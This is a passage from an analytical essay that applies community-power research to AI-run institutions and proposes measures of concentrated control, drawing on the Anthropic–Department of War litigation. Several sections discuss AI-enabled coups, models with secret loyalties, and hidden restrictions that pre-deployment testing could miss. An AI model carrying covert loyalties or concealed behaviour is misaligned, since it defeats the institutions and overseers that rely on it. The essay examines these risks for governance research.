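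Charles Heying's *Civic Elites and Corporate Delocalization* (1997) connected outside ownership with civic life more directly. Most discussion of declining civic engagement at the time focused on ordinary citizens, who were joining fewer clubs. Heying suggested that corporate executives had also contributed to the decline. As mergers and wider markets loosened their companies' ties to particular cities, they had less reason to lead local charities, cultural institutions and civic campaigns. Schulze had seen much the same withdrawal in Ypsilanti in the 1950s, but he was mainly interested in who then made the town's decisions.

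Withdrawal can damage civic life and make power look more dispersed at the same time. In a hypothetical city, eight company presidents take part in every decision about the hospital, the university and downtown. Each issue also involves four other groups, such as unions and neighbourhood associations, which take part in no other issue. The list of participants has 36 entries but only 20 different actors. The illustrative score used earlier for Lowmoor, the number of actors multiplied by the ratio of actors to entries, is 20 × 20/36, or about 11.

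Then distant corporations buy all eight companies, and the new managers stay out of local affairs. Only 12 actors remain, each active on one issue, and the score rises slightly to 12. The city has lost eight of its most active leaders, each issue has four participants instead of twelve, and nobody who was shut out before has got in. Researchers could correctly report both a decline in civic engagement and a slight fall in concentration.

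Growth-machine theory suggests that some of the old elite would stay. A manufacturer can sell its plant and leave, but landowners and developers make their money from land in that city. According to Domhoff, they remain the dominant group in local affairs even though they have little influence over large corporations' investment decisions. If he is right, outside ownership of factories affects who runs a town less than Schulze's account implies. Outside ownership of the land would matter more, and a researcher who recorded only where the largest employers have their headquarters would miss it.

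Outside ownership can also affect how much anyone in a city can do. The political scientist Clarence Stone, who studied Atlanta, argued that elected officials usually can't carry out large projects without a lasting alliance with private groups that have money and skills. He called such an alliance a regime, and he was interested in the power to get things done as well as power over other people. Atlanta's officials saw no good alternative, so they worked with downtown landowners and their allies at Coca-Cola, which sold its drinks worldwide but had its headquarters in the city.

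In the imagined city, the eight presidents may have been the only people who could raise the money for a new hospital. After they withdraw, the twelve remaining groups make a larger share of the decisions, but the hospital may never get built.

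## AI-run institutions: which features might predict concentrated control

An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI systems make or carry out a large share of the decisions, such as a benefits office where a model approves or refuses most applications. People who depend on such an office face much the same question Hunter asked about Atlanta, which is who really decides. Each of the five features of towns has a rough counterpart in AI-run institutions.

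These counterparts are guesses, because as of December 2026 no published study seems to have scored a sample of organisations on features like these and related the scores to who controls their AI systems. The evidence consists of theoretical arguments, some facts about the AI industry, and one well-documented dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until 2025).

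### Who can change, block or replace the system

The outcome to predict is the number of independent parties that can change, block or replace the AI system an institution runs on. Control is concentrated when that number is small. Two parties are independent if neither can give the other orders, so a director and the head of IT who reports to her count as one.

Eastmere is an invented county whose housing office uses a model to decide applications.

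| Party | Can change how it behaves | Can block a use of it | Can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of housing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor | Yes, through new versions | Yes, through the contract | No |
| County council | No | Yes, through the budget | Yes |
| State auditor | No | Yes | No |

Two parties can change the system, four can block it and two can replace it. Keeping these numbers separate is better than adding them up. If the council wanted a more lenient system, it could vote to replace the present one, but the auditor could then block the new one, and tenants would keep the system they have. Many vetoes make control more dispersed, but they also protect whatever is already in place, as ward elections seem to have protected neighbourhoods that didn't want apartment blocks.

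One real case is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, whose facts Judge Rita Lin sets out in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. Their contracts prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Department gave its components 180 days to remove Claude.

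Anthropic could block two uses, at least on paper. Hegseth and Trump could each replace the system, but they count as one party because the president can give the secretary orders. Judges could block the ban. Lin did so with a temporary order in March and again in August, when she found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

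Lin's March order expressly did not require the Department to use Claude. So at least three independent parties could block something, but nobody in the dispute outside the executive branch could choose which system the Department used. A single count of parties would not distinguish the power to block from the power to choose.

### Size: how many people have to cooperate

The closest equivalent to a town's population is the number of people whose cooperation an institution needs to carry out a decision. This number might matter because, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do that work and were loyal only to the leaders, the leaders would no longer need those people's cooperation.

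The same reasoning applies to a housing office. Suppose a director secretly orders the office to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood, and each person who has to take part has a 2% chance of refusing and telling a reporter. If 200 caseworkers have to take part, the chance that at least one does so is about 98%. If ten engineers can carry out the order by themselves, it is about 18%. The first figure assumes that caseworkers decide independently, which is unlikely for people who work together, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

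Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy and other systems more gradually, through ordinary incentives, without anyone planning it and without any single great advance in AI. For example, an office with 200 caseworkers that shrinks by 15% a year has 39 left after ten years, though no single year looks like a transfer of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If a strike, a scandal or a new law interrupted that progress, the office might stop shrinking at 100 caseworkers.

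Both arguments are about what could happen. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and they do not measure how many people an organisation needs today. The closest thing to a current example is in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which quotes a description of how the military could deploy Claude to identify a target, determine that the conditions for attack are met, and launch the strike. That sequence would include no officer who might object. Anthropic prohibited this use and one other. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough.

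To measure how many people have to cooperate in an institution's decisions, a researcher would have to go through a decision step by step and count the people who must act before it takes effect, leaving out anyone who only gets a copy. Total staff is a poor measure. One office might cut its caseworkers from 200 to 50 but still require two signatures for every refusal, while another keeps all 200 and lets an AI model issue refusals automatically.

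A large staff is a weaker check on power than a large population, because staff work for the people they would be resisting. Residents of a large town can organise against the mayor without losing their jobs.

AI systems add capacity without adding much independent judgement. A model can refuse orders too, and some are trained to, but 200 copies of the same model will mostly refuse or obey together. If the copies' decisions correlate at .5, the 200 are equivalent to about two independent judges (200 / (1 + 199 × .5)). If the director has had the model trained to obey her, the copies provide no independent judgement.

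### Diversification: the effective number of suppliers

The diversification score for towns was 1 minus the sum of the squared job shares. Dividing 1 by that sum instead gives the effective number of industries, which is easier to interpret because it is the number of equal-sized industries that would be just as diverse. The mill town that scored 0.34 had an effective number of about 1.5, and the town with ten equal industries had 10.

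The same calculation works for suppliers. Suppose Eastmere divides its decisions among three vendors' models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number of suppliers is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. If one company owns the first two vendors, the shares become 80% and 20%, the squares add up to 0.68, and the effective number falls to about 1.5, even though the county still has three contracts.

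Ownership is often partial. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, puts Amazon's commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion and reports that Google also has a large stake. Amazon and Google also sell their own models. A county that buys half its AI from Google and half from Anthropic has effectively 2 suppliers if the companies are independent and 1 if they count as a single company. If w is the strength of the link between them, from 0 to 1, the effective number is 2 / (1 + w), so a link of 0.15 gives about 1.7. Choosing w is a matter of judgement. The non-voting shares in Anthropic belong mainly to its strategic business partners, so a partner may share in the company's profits but have little say in what it does.

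Models also run on computers that somebody else may own. If Eastmere's first two vendors both rent their computers from the same cloud company, the county has 2.6 effective model suppliers but only 1.5 effective cloud suppliers, and if all the chips come from one manufacturer, it has one chip supplier. A model's maker can change how it behaves, and a cloud company can switch it off. A chip manufacturer ordinarily can't do either through chips it has already sold, but its prices and delivery times affect how quickly anyone can build a replacement.

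Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why there may be few suppliers of leading AI models. Training one costs a great deal, but serving another customer costs very little, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost more thinly. They also worry that the market could tip, meaning one firm gets so far ahead that customers stop considering the others. *AI monopolies*, the summary in Economic Policy, adds that AI firms have growing incentives to merge with chip makers, data owners and sellers of consumer products. An online digest, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, describes Nvidia as a near-monopoly supplier of computing power for AI.

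Their own evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. According to another version of that digest, they found fierce price competition among model makers and a new entrant that reached the top in 17 months. Figures from 2026 give some idea of what it costs to stay there. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Commitments that large should discourage newcomers, though an investor who believes in a newcomer can also supply large sums.

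Even good market data would reveal little about concentration within a single institution. Suppose 100 county offices each use one vendor, with 50 using the first, 30 the second and 20 the third. The market has 2.6 effective suppliers, but each office has only one. A study of institutions therefore needs the vendor shares within each institution, just as a study of a mill town needs data on the town's own industries rather than on American industry as a whole.

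Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, partly because they fear secret loyalties, meaning models built to covertly serve someone else. How much this helps depends on how the institution arranges the systems. Suppose each of two vendors independently has a 5% chance of supplying a disloyal model. If each model decides half the cases, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is disloyal, though it will probably control only half the decisions. If both models must agree on every case, the chance that disloyal models can push a decision through falls to 0.25%, but either model can veto any decision. The effective number is 2 under both arrangements, so it does not capture this difference.

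It also leaves out suppliers that an institution could easily switch to. After Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it apparently hadn't worked these out beforehand. Switching a system off is faster than replacing it. Trade associations told Lin's court that workflows were in disarray and that members had to re-engineer products they had built with Claude. An office with one supplier and a tested backup may have more choice in practice than one with three suppliers and no way of moving work between them.

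*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one that lives on their taxes, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI instead of people's work to behave similarly. This resembles the worry about a town that gets most of its taxes from one mill, but adding suppliers wouldn't solve it, because ten competing AI suppliers could replace a country's workers just as thoroughly as one. The relevant measure would be the share of an institution's income that depends on the people it governs or serves, which the effective number of suppliers doesn't reflect.

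Drago and Laine think better institutions alone "won't be stable" against this pressure, and also want decentralised technology that makes ordinary people more economically useful. The oil comparison gives some reason for hope as well as worry, because oil-rich countries such as Norway have remained democratic.

### Outside ownership: what the vendor can still do

The counterpart of absentee ownership is a vendor's ability to keep affecting a system after an institution has started using it. The two court rulings on Anthropic disagree about whether the company's position counted as a supply chain risk, but their accounts of what the company could do are compatible.

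Lin relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Department's systems, the model is static. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see what the Department's users type. No one can update the model like ordinary software. A new version is a newly trained model that replaces the old one, and the Department and its cloud providers test it before use.

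The government changed its case to fit these facts. In a declaration dated March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic's control over new versions of Claude was enough of a risk, though the company had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department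 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

So the vendor had almost no control over a version already in use, and a good deal over what came next. An institution can escape the second kind of control by keeping an old model, but in a fast-moving field it pays for this by falling behind. A researcher could score outside control from 0 to 4 by asking whether the vendor can:

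1. see how the institution uses the system,
2. change the system while it is running,
3. switch it off,
4. supply a new version whose behaviour the institution can't fully check.

On the evidence in Lin's ruling, the special version of Claude for national security users would score 1. The commercial version would score higher, because its safeguards can detect uses that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to allow them.

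The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Lin noted that the government never explained why testing before deployment wouldn't be enough. Suppose a new version has a hidden restriction that affects one request in 1,000. If the Department tries 500 typical requests, it has about a 39% chance of triggering the restriction, and about a 95% chance with 3,000. So thorough testing should catch a restriction that shows up in ordinary use, but it might miss one that appears only in a situation the testers haven't imagined, such as a war with a particular country.

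People disagree about whether a vendor's ability to refuse is a danger. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deceptive acts and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling depends on what a vendor does, regardless of why. The majority would probably answer that a commander whose software refuses an order has the same problem whatever the vendor's motives.

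Anthropic's contract added an independent party that could object to two uses of the system, and removing the company left one fewer such party, whatever the motive. According to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, swore that it had offered a clause disclaiming any right to veto lawful operational decisions. That clause would have made the company's veto narrower than the Department feared, but the veto would still have covered two kinds of use.

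#### Who controls the vendor

If a vendor can change the next version of a system, it matters who can tell the vendor what to do. Anthropic calls its own structure "novel" in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Ordinary investors will get Class A shares with one vote each. This is the only one of five classes for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board through its own class of shares.

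The effective number is misleading for votes. If the founders' company had 50.1% of the votes and 499 investors had 0.1% each, the squared shares would add up to about 0.25, giving an effective number of about 4 voters. Yet the founders' company would win every general vote, so only one party would be in control. For votes, a researcher therefore has to ask who can win, as in the decisional method. Shares of supply are different, because a vendor with 50.1% of an institution's decisions doesn't control the other 49.9%.

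The founders don't have full control, because the trust chooses most of the directors. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, the company has between one and two independent parties at the top for now, and that number may change without customers noticing.

The analogy with absentee ownership is weakest when outside owners stay out of local affairs. Schulze's branch managers in Ypsilanti left the town's decisions to local people. Eastmere's vendor might never contact the county, but the way it trained the model would still influence every application the model decides. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, with principles such as respect for privacy. An institution that buys Claude gets those principles,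 whether or not it would have chosen them. The finding that power tended to be more dispersed in towns with absentee-owned firms is therefore no reason to expect the same from outside control of AI.

A vendor also serves many customers at once, so a leading model maker that changed its next version could shift decisions at thousands of institutions in the same month. A factory owner in Chicago who became more demanding would affect only the towns where he had plants.

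### Party competition: rivals who could win a change of system

An organised group with a real chance of getting the AI system changed or replaced is an institution's equivalent of party competition. It might be a nurses' union with its own technical adviser, a minority on the board, or a tenants' association that has raised money for an audit. As in a town, a director who could lose would have a reason to listen to people who might help the other side.

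Competition between vendors is different from competition for control within an institution. Suppose one hospital has changed vendors three times in six years, each time because its chief executive preferred another product. A second hospital has kept the same vendor, but its doctors and nurses have voted on the contract twice and come close to ending it. The second hospital has more competition for control, even though the first has changed vendors more often. Korinek and Vipra found price competition among vendors, which helps an opposition within an institution only if one exists.

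The Pentagon case shows that vendor competition may do little for people outside the institution. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. Those vendors made it easier for him to replace Claude. Henderson warned that whoever took Anthropic's place would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier must sign the same terms, the Department could have ten suppliers and none could block a use. The effective number of suppliers would then be a misleading predictor of concentrated control wherever one customer can dictate terms.

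The more it costs to replace an AI system, the better a rival has to be. Suppose Eastmere pays $2 million a year for its system under a five-year contract, and moving records and retraining staff would cost $3 million. A rival would have to be 30% cheaper over the contract, or better by an equivalent amount, to justify the switch financially. If AI systems that write software cut the cost of moving to $500,000, the rival would need an advantage of only 5%. The tenants' association could then win the argument for switching much more easily, and so could a director who wanted a more obedient system.

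Researchers could measure competition by counting how often, over the last five years, an organised group proposed another system or a major change, and how often it won. An absence of contests is hard to interpret, because staff and clients may be content or may have learned that objecting is pointless. Bachrach and Baratz raised the same difficulty about towns.

Elections are public and happen on fixed dates, while an AI contract may renew automatically. Most importantly, the people a system makes decisions about usually have no vote on it. A tenant in Eastmere can vote for the county council every few years but can't vote on the model. Poor residents can at least offer a party their votes, but they may have nothing to offer a private insurer or employer except their business, and sometimes not even that.

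### Reformed rules: what efficiency removes

Critics of city reform thought it had removed the people through whom poorer residents got a hearing. An institution that adopts AI for efficiency might do something similar if the AI replaces caseworkers, because an applicant who is refused can explain to a caseworker that the form has the wrong address.

A simple index of reform could add one point for each of these:

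- No person reviews a decision before it takes effect.
- The institution has closed the local offices or desks where people could object face to face.
- Appeals go to the same system that made the decision.

This index would run from 0 to 3, like the old one for cities. The first item overlaps with size, because removing reviewers also means the institution needs fewer people's cooperation. A study would therefore have trouble separating the two effects.

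Efficiency might also help people object. Suppose, using invented figures, that Eastmere refuses 10,000 applications a year. When appealing means a day off work, 2% of those refused appeal, and a human panel reverses 30% of those decisions, or 60. The county then introduces a chatbot that drafts appeals in five minutes, and 10% appeal. But the model that made the original decisions now reviews the appeals and reverses only 3%, or 30, so half as many people succeed even though five times as many appeal. If the human panel had stayed and still reversed 30%, 300 would have succeeded. A researcher should therefore record the number of reversals as well as the number of complaints, though reversals are an imperfect measure because a better model would make fewer mistakes to reverse.

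The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence of a government choosing speed over procedures for objecting, though the objector was a company rather than a member of the public. The law that Lin considered required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. She found that he had merely asserted that none were available and had not told Congress which ones he had considered. She also found that the official who wrote the risk assessment was negotiating the contract. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a "clean break" because examining each contractor's uses of Claude would have caused delay and expense. It also held that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company later had a chance to respond and failed to change the secretary's mind.

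Michael's complaint about Anthropic's supposed "approval role" is another example. He based it on a meeting where, as he recalled, the company said the Department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Someone running a military operation would find this delay absurd, but someone worried about mass surveillance might consider a call to an outsider the most valuable part of the contract. Counting such steps in an index of reform doesn't show which are worth the delay.

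As with city charters, the cause could also run the other way, because a director who already controls everything may be the one who can most easily abolish the appeals panel.

### A test with 85 institutions

A researcher could test these five guesses much as Clark tested his on 51 cities, and could avoid some of the old problems by drawing a random sample from a complete list of one kind of institution, such as county benefits offices. Institutions that have been in the news would be a bad sample for the same reason that Atlanta and New Haven were.

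How many are needed depends on how strong a relation the researcher wants to be able to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, the approximate formula is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = .3, z is about 0.31 and the required sample is about 85 offices. A correlation of this size is modest, accounting for 9% of the variation in control, but nothing in the research on towns suggests that a single feature will account for much more. If only half of the offices agree to take part, the researcher has to approach 170.

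Researchers should ask the same questions of people in the same positions at every office. These might include the director, the heads of IT and purchasing, a union official, the chair of the body that oversees the office, the vendor's account manager, and someone from an organisation of clients. Using one instrument everywhere, as Clark did, keeps differences in method from being mistaken for differences between institutions.

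| Feature | Question for every institution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How many people must act before an unpopular decision takes effect? | The number, on a logarithmic scale |
| Diversification | What share of decisions depends on each independent supplier? | Effective number of suppliers |
| Outside ownership | Can the vendor see use, change the running system, switch it off, or supply new versions the institution can't fully check? | 0 to 4 |
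| Organised rivals | How often in five years did an organised group seek a change of system, and how often did it win? | Contests and wins |
| Reformed rules | Has the office removed review before decisions, places to object in person, and separate appeals? | 0 to 3 |

Researchers need two measures of control. The first is formal control, measured by the number of independent parties that contracts, laws and technical access allow to change, block or replace the system. Most of this information is available in documents. The second is control in practice, measured by tracing the same three decisions in every office and recording who took part and who prevailed. These could be the choice of the system, the last important change to it, and the most serious complaint about it. An office where four parties could block the system but the director has won every time will look dispersed on the first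 measure and concentrated on the second. If a feature correlates with only one measure, the evidence supports a claim about that kind of control only.

Some of the correlations would appear by definition unless the researcher takes care. Eastmere's vendor is one of the two parties that can change the system. If it could no longer supply new versions, Eastmere's score for outside ownership would fall by a point, and the number of parties able to change the system would fall from two to one. Outside ownership would then seem to go with dispersed control everywhere, because the vendor counts towards both measures. The researcher can avoid this by leaving the vendor out of the count of parties when testing outside ownership. A rival group that has won a change of system also shows up in the traced decisions, so contests over those three decisions shouldn't count towards the score for organised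 rivals.

Testing five features against two measures gives ten correlations. Requiring each to pass at the 0.5% level, to limit the chance of a false finding, raises the necessary sample from 85 to about 142. A researcher who can study only 85 could choose one feature and one measure as the main test, announce it in advance, and treat the other nine as suggestions for the next study.

Having too few vendors might be a worse problem than having too few institutions. If the 85 offices buy from five companies, the study has only five independent cases for any fact about the companies, such as whether the founders control the votes. With five cases, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be significant, however many offices the researcher visits. Contract terms, backup systems and appeal rules differ between offices even when the vendor is the same, so the study is much more likely to learn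 something about those.

Even a strong correlation from one survey wouldn't show whether losing the appeals panel concentrates control or concentrated control leads to losing the panel. Visiting the same offices again three years later would help. It would help more if a state required some offices to add a second supplier or a human appeals panel for reasons unrelated to who controlled them, much as happened with wards on California's school boards.
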